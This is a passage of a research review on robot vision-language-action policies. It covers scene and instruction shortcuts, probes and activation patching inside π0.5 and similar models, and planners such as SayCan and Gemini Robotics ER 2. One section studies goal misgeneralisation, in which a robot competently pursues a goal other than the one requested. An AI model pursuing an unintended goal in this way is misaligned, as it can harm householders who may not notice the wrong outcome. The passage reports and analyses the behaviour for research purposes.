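Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, checked in the simulator that each was physically possible, and gave π0.5 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 21.4% of attempts, compared with 93.8% on the 40 original tasks. When the instruction was changed to specify a different object to pick up, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of attempts, with rates for individual tasks ranging from 0% to 80%. It failed in all 260 attempts where the instruction gave a different destination for the object.

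A failure could still mean that the robot understood the request but lacked the skill, so Fang and colleagues recorded what the robot did instead. They gave policies 50 alternative tasks based on LIBERO scenes and found that the policies often completed the scene's usual task instead of the requested one. On average, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the usual task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

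Three policies followed instructions more often when Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the scene. In the group of tasks where they tried this, the average success rate rose from 20% to 40% with the same instructions. A scene with fewer objects is also easier to work in, so removing a different object would have been a useful comparison. Still, the policies could evidently do many of these tasks, and they seem to have gone to the usual object instead when it was present.

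This is a *scene shortcut*, in which the scene triggers its usual task whatever the instruction asks for. It can affect very short movements as well as whole tasks. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on movements in a single direction, such as lowering an object. With its normal images, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. When the researchers replaced the image with one from a recording of the opposite movement, this fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With a blank image, it was 63%. The blank image might have confused the policy just by being unfamiliar, but confusion wouldn't explain why the image from the opposite movement so often sent the arm the wrong way.

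### When the words retrieve a remembered movement

If the scene reveals the task, one response is to record many tasks in the same scene. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboFollow*, with 75 simulated tasks in six types of starting scene, four of which had 16 tasks each. The scene left an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 for the four LIBERO groups. They trained nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations and scored each policy's intent separately from its execution, so a robot that reached for the right block but dropped it still got credit for its choice.

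π0.5 did use the instructions. Its average intent score was 55.7%, and it fell to 12.3% when the instruction was empty. On familiar tasks that involved positions, such as "pick up the block to the right of the red ball", it scored 99.1%. But when the researchers swapped the red ball with another object and kept the instruction, the score fell to 45.5%. π0 fell from 98.2% to zero. Since training had included the movements that the new arrangement required, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. For π0 especially, "to the right of the red ball" seems to have become the name of a place on the table.

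π0.5 also did poorly on new combinations of familiar words. In another scene, the training instructions used "red" and "cube" but never "red cube". On instructions that recombined words in this way, π0.5's intent score was 32.4%, compared with 100% on the training instructions. Because the training instructions shared the same scene, the policy couldn't have learned to choose a movement from the scene alone, but it could have learned each complete instruction as a label for one movement.

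To look for this pattern directly, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, altered LIBERO tasks so that they usually required a new movement, then labelled what π0.5 did in 381 attempts. It repeated the original task in 52%, did another task from its training in 15%, and mixed familiar tasks in a few more. It did what the altered task required, or came close, in 27%, and its movements were incoherent in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and mostly agreed about which ones looked like familiar behaviour.

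When the policy repeated the original task, either the scene or the words could have been the cause, because in many of these attempts both were largely the same as in training. The switches to another task are more informative. They were common in the Goal group, where all the tasks share one scene and the policy almost always does the right task when given a training instruction, so the new words almost certainly caused the switches there. This is an *instruction shortcut*, in which the words trigger a remembered movement that may not be the one the present scene requires.

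In nine attempts, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them by ten centimetres. Every time, the arm followed the object now near the target's old position, although the instruction named the other one. So the policy used the words to pick a familiar movement and the images mainly to adjust it.

### Goal misgeneralisation

AI safety researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, someone asked π0.5 to put a plate on a cabinet, and it neatly put a bowl there instead. This kind of failure may be worse than dropping the plate, because a householder can usually see that a robot has dropped something but may not notice that it has thrown away the wrong letter.

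Both shortcuts fit this description and arise in the same way. If a scene has only one task, "put the bowl on the cabinet" and "do what people usually do in this scene" call for the same movements. Demonstrations equally consistent with two goals can't teach a policy which one its trainers intended. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much, as with the driving network that learned to brake in response to a dashboard light. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original recordings to all of them, success after a swap or a change of target stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

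It is less clear whether the robot has a wrong goal or no goal at all. The arm that followed a shifted object compensated for a disturbance, which meets part of Dung's standard for attributing a goal. But the tests moved the object only ten centimetres, and didn't establish whether the robot would go round an obstacle or retry a failed grasp to reach the wrong object. A well-practised reaching movement that adjusts to the camera images could explain the results without the robot representing any outcome.

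The wrong goal can also change from one occasion to the next. A person who preferred bowls to plates would move bowls in many kitchens, whereas a policy with a scene shortcut moves whatever people moved in each scene in its recordings. With an instruction shortcut, the choice also depends on the wording. In both cases, it may be more accurate to say that the policy has a collection of cues, each triggering its own competent behaviour, than that it has acquired one mistaken goal.

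### Training against the shortcuts

People can weaken a scene shortcut by recording several tasks in one scene, so that the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. Recording the same instruction in several scenes that require different movements can weaken an instruction shortcut, because the policy can't choose the right movement from the words alone.

Researchers train models by pairing suitable movements with *counterfactual instructions*, which ask for something other than the scene's usual task. Fang and colleagues tried this on a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and tested it on four other tasks, ten times each. It succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the other tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. The samples are small, but the improvement took only two demonstrations per additional task.

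Adding tasks doesn't always work as well. When Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 further on one of their new tasks, success rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from zero to 28%, but only to 4% when they included all the original tasks. With 16 new tasks from different groups and no original ones, success fell from 26.2% to 6.2%. They see this as a fundamental limit of current models, but their training method may be a better explanation, since they used one graphics card with small batches and adjusted the network through a small set of added parameters. In the RoboFollow tests, a single π0.5 network learned all 75 tasks and completed about 80% to 100% of attempts in each group under familiar conditions, though it had trouble with new combinations.

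For the instruction shortcut, Chen and colleagues created pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction and different required movements. In simulation they mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded path to match, and kept the new demonstration only if the robot succeeded when it followed that path. Each training update then used both members of a pair. This raised π0.5's average success after position swaps from 36% to 59%. (Their figure before the remedy is higher than Xu and colleagues' 21%, but the two groups trained and tested the policy differently, and Chen and colleagues also corrected the way in which the benchmark delivered instructions.)

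The camera image has to show which of the two movements is right. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main objects in similar parts of the image. The policy then had the same words and nearly the same picture for two different movements, and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, solved the problem. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark whose recordings already contain suitable pairs, training on the pairs together raised completion of five-task sequences from 58% to 76% without new demonstrations.

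Other remedies change how the network trains. Xu and colleagues first train the part that produces movements on images alone, and add the instruction only in a second stage. Once the network has learned which movements are typical in a scene, the instruction is the main thing left that can reduce its loss. The resulting policy averaged 27% across the LIBERO-PRO tests, compared with 11% for π0.5. Lian and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours movements from which the instruction is easier to infer than from the scene alone. This raised success in the RoboCasa kitchens from 47.8% to 52.6%. Lin and colleagues do nearly the opposite of Xu and colleagues. They cut existing demonstrations into short movements, give each a new label such as "lift", and first train the policy on these labels and movements without images.

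It is also possible to strengthen the effect of the words after training. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerate the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

Suppose the usual object is straight ahead and the requested one is 20 centimetres to the left. If the policy heads straight ahead without the instruction and 12 centimetres to the left with it, ω = 1.5 increases that shift to 18 centimetres. A value of 3 would increase it to 36 centimetres and overshoot the object. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained policy for the movement without the instruction, π0.5's success rate on the alternative LIBERO tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

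Guo and colleagues tested a similar correction in one of their scenes with 16 tasks. Even at ω = 1.2, it lowered π0.5's intent score on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 55.9%. They suggest that, because such a scene has no usual task, the movement predicted without the instruction is a guess among 16 possibilities, and exaggerating the difference from that guess mostly adds noise. The method seems to counteract scene shortcuts, but it can't teach a policy what a new combination of words means.

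Lian and colleagues' method didn't improve performance on new combinations in that scene either, nor did a better language network. Guo and colleagues substituted a network that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene, compared with three for the one in π0.5. Yet the policy they built on the better network had an intent score of only 6.3% when objects changed places. A robot may therefore reach for the wrong cube even when its language network can identify the right one.

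### How far the results carry over to real robots

Both shortcuts also appear to affect real robots. Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in front of a robot arm and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one with each of the others. The gripper touched the correct cup in only 20% of attempts when they asked for the left one and 30% when they asked for the right one. A real arm trained on Chen and colleagues' paired demonstrations succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts at positions that weren't in its training data, compared with 3 of 40 after standard training. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations can't explain the improvement.

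It is harder to say how large the effect is on real robots. In a small real-robot trial by Guo and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from training and 6 of 40 with new ones. But the new instructions were for different tasks, some of which may have been harder to carry out, and even with familiar instructions the model failed far more often than in simulation. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a real-robot test that better separates the effect of the instruction from the difficulty of the task. The test's 11 tasks share the same objects, containers and basic movements, and one part changes only the wording of the instruction while the scene and required behaviour stay the same.

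Real robots also showed abilities that the simulated scores might cast doubt on. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 50% and 60% of attempts with two objects that weren't in the data for its final stage of training. In four of its five failures with one of them, it went after a more familiar object. Xu and colleagues found that π0.5 handled new verbs and nouns well when the objects were familiar and it received one instruction at a time. But when one prompt asked it to fill a storage box and then put something on a plate, it tried to put everything in the box and hardly ever got to the plate.

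Nearly all of these experiments include a final stage of training on a small set of tasks, which may create the shortcuts or strengthen them. The experiments are good evidence about adapting a general model to a narrow job, which is a common use. They are weaker evidence about a model used with the full variety of its original training. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts in the final stage would have closed the gap in their own experiments, but they note that the developers of π0.7 report better instruction-following from more diverse data and more detailed inputs.

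## Is there a goal inside the model that controls what the robot does?

When a robot reaches for the wrong cup, its movements don't show whether the network failed to identify the right one or identified it but didn't use that information. To distinguish the two, researchers study the network's internal activity, which is the numbers it computes as it turns images and words into movement.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers use to test whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. They record the activity in many situations and label each recording with, for example, the object that the instruction named. They train the classifier to predict the labels from some of the recordings and check it on the others. In an *intervention*, researchers change some of the activity while the network is running and see whether the robot's action changes.

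A made-up network with two internal numbers shows why they need both methods. One number, p, gives the side of the table where the cup usually stands, and the other, q, gives the side where it stands now, with 1 for right and −1 for left. The arm's movement is

movement = 0.9p + 0.1q

If the cup usually stands on the right and someone moves it to the left, p is 1 and q is −1, so the arm moves 0.8 to the right. A probe could read the cup's new position from q every time, but q has little effect on the arm. If researchers change q from −1 to 1, the movement only increases from 0.8 to 1, whereas changing p from 1 to −1 sends the arm to the left.

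### Names that probes can read

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found something similar in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. They kept LIBERO scenes fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object. π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of attempts and for the newly named one in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of attempts.

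Yet probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both networks. The probes used activity from the parts of each network that process the instruction. Because the instruction contains the name, a probe could recover it even if the network had never connected the name with anything in the image. The probes do rule out the possibility that the networks lose the name altogether.

Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5 before and after its final stage of training. Before that stage, the network's activity was similar whenever the instruction named the same object, even in different scenes. Afterwards, activity in the network's middle layers depended mainly on the scene. This fits the scene shortcut, in which a scene triggers the task usually done there, but Jiang and colleagues say it doesn't establish a cause.

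Their other evidence comes from *attention*. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each word, each small patch of the image and each step of the planned movement, and attention weights determine how much each list draws on the others. By a measure based on these weights, the instruction supplied 26% to 28% of what went into π0.5's movements on LIBERO, and about 10% on real robots. But a small share doesn't necessarily mean a small influence. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the instruction's share was about 1.7%, yet replacing it with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%.

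### Attention follows the object but the arm often doesn't

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether π0.5 can locate the objects it fails to reach. In five LIBERO tasks, they swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five other VLAs closed the gripper at the object's original position in 796 of 800 attempts and never on the object itself. π0.5 closed it there in 121 of 200 attempts and on the moved object in 42.

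They then measured the attention from the object's name to each patch of the main camera image. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received 6.4 times the average attention when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. The attention therefore depends on both the name and the current image. In π0, the attention didn't follow the object. Both policies are built on PaliGemma, whose attention follows a moved object before any robot training. π0 had lost this ability by the end of its general robot training, before it was adapted to LIBERO.

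So π0.5 appears to locate the object, but the arm usually goes somewhere else. Either the location has no effect on the arm, or something else outweighs it. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement. On the route through the image, information passes from the words to the image patches, and then to the part of the network that generates movements. On the direct route, it passes straight from the words to that part. They blocked a route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the images and the instruction unchanged.

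| Route blocked | Gripper first closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 |

(With nothing blocked, the count is 29 instead of 42 because it leaves out two tasks in which the object had moved to a place where another task's target usually stands. The arm might have gone there out of habit.)

The drop from 29 to 0 shows that the route through the image already guides some of the arm's movements. The rise from 29 to 64 shows that the direct route often pulls the arm away from the object. Blocking the direct route also raised the number of successful attempts from 15 to 81, which can exceed 64 because it covers all five tasks. The extra reaches depended on the image, since they nearly disappeared when both routes were blocked.

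π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead the arm to the object when it is in its usual place, and they conflict only when someone moves it.

This argument has a possible gap, because the attention measurements show information moving from the image to the words, whereas the blocked route carries it from the words to the image patches. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the object's name with another object's and measured how much the activity for each image patch changed. In π0.5, the patches showing the two named objects typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest. The name therefore seems to reach the right part of the image in π0.5.

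By the strict count, neither cut made π0 reach to the moved object. Two policies can therefore return to the object's old position for different reasons, and watching the arm doesn't reveal those reasons.

The two groups disagree about what π0.5 does when the scene stays the same and the instruction names a different object. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the arm went to the newly named object's usual place in 157 of 200 attempts and to the place of the scene's original task in only 36. That is mostly an instruction shortcut, in which the words trigger a remembered movement, while Jiang and colleagues saw mostly a scene shortcut. Part of the difference could arise because these tasks have only two usual places for their targets, so the newly named object's usual place may be where the original object stands. Zhang and colleagues chose objects for which the two places differ, but Jiang and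 colleagues' scoring doesn't separate them. However, Jiang and colleagues recorded almost no attempts at any third object, so this overlap would have to be nearly complete to explain the whole difference. The two groups' copies of π0.5 may also behave differently.

### Strengthening the route through the image

π0.5 generates a movement by starting from noise and repeatedly adding a velocity. Zhang and colleagues used the effects of the two routes to change this velocity. At every step, their method computes the normal velocity v, a second velocity with the main camera's patches blocked from reading the object names, and a third with the direct route blocked. It then calculates

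g = v − velocity with the image route blocked

d = v − velocity with the direct route blocked

new velocity = v + a·g − b·d

Here g is the effect of the image route and d is the effect of the direct route. Zhang and colleagues set a to 5, which greatly strengthens the image route's effect, and b to 1, which removes the direct route's effect.

Suppose positive velocities lead towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. The normal velocity is −0.6. It becomes −0.8 when the image route is blocked and 0.1 when the direct route is blocked, so g is −0.6 − (−0.8) = 0.2 and d is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7. The new velocity is −0.6 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1, which is positive, so the arm turns towards the object.

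The guidance method of Fang and colleagues exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, which can send the arm to the old place even faster. If the velocity is −0.1 without an instruction and the instruction changes it by −0.5, their recommended setting of 1.5 gives −0.1 + 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.85. This seems to have happened with a can of alphabet soup. After the can moved, their method reduced the number of times π0.5 reached for it from 21 to 5 out of 50.

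With the two effects adjusted separately, π0.5 reached the moved object in 52.6% of attempts in LIBERO's Object group, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. It reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 attempts, up from none. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method involves no further training and doesn't tell the policy where the object is, so the policy must already have had the information and the skill, at least in the attempts that changed from failure to success.

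In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to empty parts of the table.

| Distance moved | Reached the object, before and after | Completed the task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 100%, 100% | 47.5%, 85% |
| 20–30 cm | 55%, 100% | 57.5%, 75% |
| Over 30 cm | 24%, 50% | 6%, 13% |

The method worked much less well at long distances, where the arm reached only 50% of the objects. When the researchers replaced g with a push in the object's true direction, the arm reached 81%, so the policy's own signal is evidently too weak or too inaccurate for large moves. The method also failed with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the attention from its name was barely focused on the bottle and g had no reliable direction. Jiang and colleagues' one published example of attention staying on the wrong object also involves barbecue sauce, so that example may not be typical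 of π0.5.

In scenes with a changed layout, success fell from 85.8% to 82.5%. A competing method that retrains the network reached 78.8% of the moved objects in the Object group, well above 52.6%. All these tests were in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also chose a and b using some of the starting positions they later used for evaluation, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they are.

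### Transplanting a target

Blocking a route shows that some information on it matters, but not which information. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, investigated this in π0.5 and two other open-source VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another.

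Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction asks for the banana, which is now on the left. The researchers copy some of the model's internal activity from the second run into the first. If this activity represents "banana", the arm should turn right, towards the banana in the first scene. If it represents only "left", the arm should continue towards the apple. Other pairs of runs keep the instruction or the scene the same, so that the researchers can test a change of location without a change of object.

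Each transplant's score is the distance the planned path shifted towards the other object, divided by the distance between the two objects. If the objects are 20 centimetres apart and the path shifts by 15 centimetres, the score is 0.75. In early layers, activity copied from the noun in the instruction determined which object the arm headed for, wherever that object was. In later layers, the copied activity determined the location the arm headed for.

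The part of the model that generates movements depended mostly on one to three neighbouring layers. In π0.5, copying the activity of three such layers from a run with a different target location moved the robot's path more than 70% of the way towards the path in that run. When the two runs had different objects in the same location, copying this activity changed the path by at most 2.2%. The activity in these layers therefore seems to specify where to reach, but little about which object is there.

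The finding also held in complete rollouts. After adaptation, a version of MolmoBot that read only layer 24, inside the important band, succeeded in 44.5% of simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the original, which reads all 36 layers. A version that read only layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%.

This largely agrees with Zhang and colleagues' account, because the image patches in π0.5 carried a target location that depended on the instruction. But later activity at the words also carried such a location. Blocking the direct route may therefore have removed some information about the object's current location along with the pull towards its old location. If so, 64 underestimates the number of reaches that the current location could produce.

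The transplants covered only the first moment of an attempt, with 13 pairs of objects in two locations. Swann and colleagues calculated the resulting paths but did not run them. They also note that what they call a location may be a set of coordinates or the beginnings of a movement plan.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task, then inserted it at every step while the model faced another scene with another instruction. The model followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. In a test on a real arm, someone moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm still opened its gripper at the recorded position, sometimes holding the wrong block and sometimes holding nothing.

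Grant and colleagues conclude that the activity is a movement programme tied to fixed coordinates. They argue that if it had represented a goal such as "soup in the basket", the robot should have looked for the soup in the new scene. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they replaced activity in layers 16 and 17 of the part that generates movements, which has 18 layers in π0.5. Activity so close to the output may be little more than finished commands, and replaying those would repeat the old path whatever the earlier layers represented.

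They also transplanted activity into the part of the model that processes images and words. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of attempts at LIBERO's Goal tasks. When the instruction was still empty but they transplanted activity recorded under the correct one, it succeeded in 80%. Activity in that part is therefore enough to select the task, but it could encode a stored label for a familiar movement rather than an outcome.

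### Where the methods are unreliable

The size of a change in a network's activity is not a reliable guide to its effect on the robot's movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) traces the effects of altered LIBERO instructions through the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movement. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "right" instead of "left", and much less to more abstract wording or the name of an object that wasn't there. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but left the overall pattern of activity comparatively unchanged. The measurements used recorded demonstrations and show whether words influence the movement, but not whether the network interprets them correctly.

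Testing every layer by transplant takes a lot of computing, so researchers often estimate the effect from a slope:

estimated effect = change in activity × slope of the result at the starting point

Estimating a transplant's effect from the slope works if the result changes in a roughly straight line as the activity changes. If the result is the square of the activity and a transplant raises the activity from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. Wulff and Cangelosi found that such estimates closely matched the effects of real transplants in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. A map of π0.5's important layers based on these estimates therefore needs to be checked with real transplants.

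The search for meaningful features has a similar problem. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a small number of active features, which researchers then try to name. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 steps of an action chunk before this conversion, and the reconstruction still captured more than 95% of the variation. But it had lost most of what the robot needed. When they put the reconstruction back into the policy, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

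The comparison between policies is also uncertain, because the metric that gave the 99.6% figure excludes steps at which the movement resembled both tasks about equally. These were 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for another policy, X-VLA.

### Comparing an agent's moves with its own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes in a setting much simpler than a kitchen. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, receives a maze as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. Because the whole maze is visible, the researchers can calculate the best moves and compare the model's choices with them.

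Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode a rough map of the maze from the model's activity, including its own position and the goal's. This helps to explain mistakes. Suppose the goal is on the right and the model moves left. If the decoded map shows the goal on the left, the model may have moved sensibly based on a wrong map. If the map shows the goal on the right, the move needs another explanation. They found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with its maps. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next step.

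The researchers also tested the model's behaviour for false goals. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Its success with the locked door is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the model sometimes fetches the key even when it doesn't need it.

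Applied to robots, this method suggests different explanations for π0 and π0.5. When π0 returns to an object's old place, it may be reaching reasonably based on an outdated location. That explanation fits π0.5 less well, because its attention often lands on the object's new position while the arm goes to the old one. But attention is only a rough guide to what a network represents, and even a probe that decodes a map perfectly wouldn't show that the map drives the moves. Showing that would require intervening on the map and checking whether the moves change, both in Arghal and colleagues' maze and in the robots.

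### From a location to an outcome

The interventions on robot policies give good evidence that an internal target location partly guides reaching. A target location is less than a goal, such as having the mug on the rack, because it specifies only where the hand should move now. A robot with a goal should keep pursuing it after an interruption, be able to use other means, and recognise when it has achieved it.

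*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a probe predicted from MolmoBot's internal activity whether the gripper was touching the object, with 91.3% accuracy. The probe's accuracy stayed well above chance when the researchers moved the simulated object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp. The network's activity therefore reflects contact itself to some extent, and not only how long the task has been running.

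The same researchers could also decode the current stage of the task: reaching, grasping, carrying or placing. Freezing the arm for a few steps while it was reaching shifted the decoded stage towards grasping and raised the share of steps with a command to close the gripper by 43 percentage points. Freezing it while it was placing the object lowered that share by 68 points, so the gripper tended to open. The researchers suggest that the arm stops in demonstrations whenever the gripper opens or closes, so the policy treats a motionless arm as a sign that the next stage has begun.

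MolmoBot doesn't receive its previous actions as input, so it has to work out what stage of the task it has reached each time it acts. It can pause halfway to an object and then close its gripper on the air, which a person wouldn't do. This is direct evidence against robust persistence in one policy, though a policy with a longer memory might do better. Bhardwaj and colleagues have used probes to decode task progress from VLAs, but this doesn't show that the networks compare the scene with a desired outcome and stop because the two match.

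In the nearest thing to such a comparison, the researchers changed the activity that encodes the wrist's angle, as though the wrist had already turned by 20 or 40 degrees. The policy turned the wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of false rotation. When they kept up the change at every step, the wrist ended up turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the false rotation. This suggests that MolmoBot corrects its posture towards a preferred angle, as a thermostat corrects towards a set temperature. But the policy could do this by reproducing the corrections that demonstrators made from each posture, without representing the purpose of the wrist's position.

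The least tested of these abilities is using an internal representation of an outcome to find new ways of achieving it. Zhang and colleagues made the arm reach objects in new places, which required movements that the released policy rarely produced, but they did not block the arm's path to the objects. A stricter test would transplant the internal activity for "mug in the sink" into a robot that is carrying a mug to the rack, then put a chair in its path and knock the mug from its gripper. If the robot went round the chair, picked up the mug and stopped once the mug was in the sink, the transplanted activity would be doing much more than selecting where to reach.

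## What sets the goals and subgoals of current robots?

A request like "tidy the kitchen" doesn't specify which objects to move or where to put them, so it gives little guidance to a policy trained on instructions like "put the bowl on the stove". In many current robots, a person states such a goal and a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, splits it into subgoals. A behaviour model then moves the arms to carry out each one. Some part of the system must also judge when a subgoal is complete, so that the robot can start the next one or stop.

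### Choosing from a list of skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a wheeled robot with one arm. Later designs still resemble their system, SayCan. The language model couldn't see the kitchen. It worked from a list of short skills, such as "find a sponge", and for each skill the robot had a policy and a value function. Here the value function estimates, from the camera image, how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now. SayCan gives every skill on the list a score:

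score = usefulness for the request × chance of success now

The usefulness is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a usefulness of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The robot is unlikely to succeed in picking up a sponge it can't see, so the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying usefulness by chance of success gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds this step to the language model's input and scores the list again. It stops when "done" has the highest score.

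Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a copy of an office kitchen. It chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly but completed 60%, so the change of room affected the robot's movements more than its plans. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the copy fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for requests where the right step depended on what the robot had already done or was holding.

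When the researchers gave the full requests directly to the policy, it completed none of the 101. Unfamiliar wording explains part of this failure, because matching each request to the nearest known command raised success on single-skill requests to 60%, though success on the others stayed at zero. This shows that a policy trained on short commands in 2022 needed a planner above it, but not that every policy will.

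The language model chose the subgoals from a list that engineers had written. It couldn't send the robot for a mop unless someone had given the robot that skill. It could interpret a goal to some extent. For example, when someone who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple.

SayCan also relied on the language model to end the task, although the model received no feedback about the result. If the robot dropped the sponge on the way, only the estimates of success could reflect the change. Most failures on long requests came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

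### A planner that watches the robot

Google DeepMind's current system addresses this weakness by dividing the work between two main models (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model that receives the person's request, monitors the room, works out the steps, sends them to the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done.

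The reasoning model calls the VLA as a tool, much as a program calls a function, and developers can replace the VLA with something else. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor at directing tasks with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation and with a person steering the robot. In the last case, the model set subgoals for a person who controlled the robot's movements, which reverses the usual roles.

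Judging completion is still difficult. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could sort video frames into five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among equally common bands. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and was right 91.3% of the time. As with the success rates for single steps, errors could still accumulate in a long job, since ten such moments in a row would all go right only about 40% of the time. A robot that looks again and repeats a failed step would do better.

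A written record can also help. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of the completed steps, the current state and the next intention. In two simulators and on a low-cost real robot, the summary raised the average success rate for each stage and reduced failures in which the robot confused stages. MolmoBot, which could mistake a pause for the end of a reach, has no such record. The summary helped less with movements that depend on delicate contact, where the difficulty is carrying out the step.

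Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe steps, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The model card for ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to a separate safety report for the results. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed the work once the area was clear.

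A reasoning model that can refuse gives the robot a way to decline a job, which the basic large behaviour model lacks. But its developers chose what counts as unsafe, and when the robot asks for help, a person makes the decision. Refusing and asking for help limit how the robot pursues the householder's goal, but they don't give it another goal. Resuming after an interruption is closer to the persistence that people expect of an agent with a goal, although in this system the planner can provide that persistence even if the policy that moves the arms has no memory.

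### Subgoals in words and pictures

π0.7, the Physical Intelligence model, also has layers. While the robot is working, the policy receives a prompt that might give the task as "clean up the kitchen" and the current subtask as "open the fridge door". As well as high quality, the prompt requests a fairly high speed. Ai and colleagues set the speed for each task so that only about 15% of the recorded attempts were faster. The subtask comes either from a person or from a *high-level policy*, a second network with the same basic design that outputs text. It reads the camera images, the overall task and the earlier subtasks, then writes the next one. By moving on to a new subtask, it also judges implicitly that the last one is finished.

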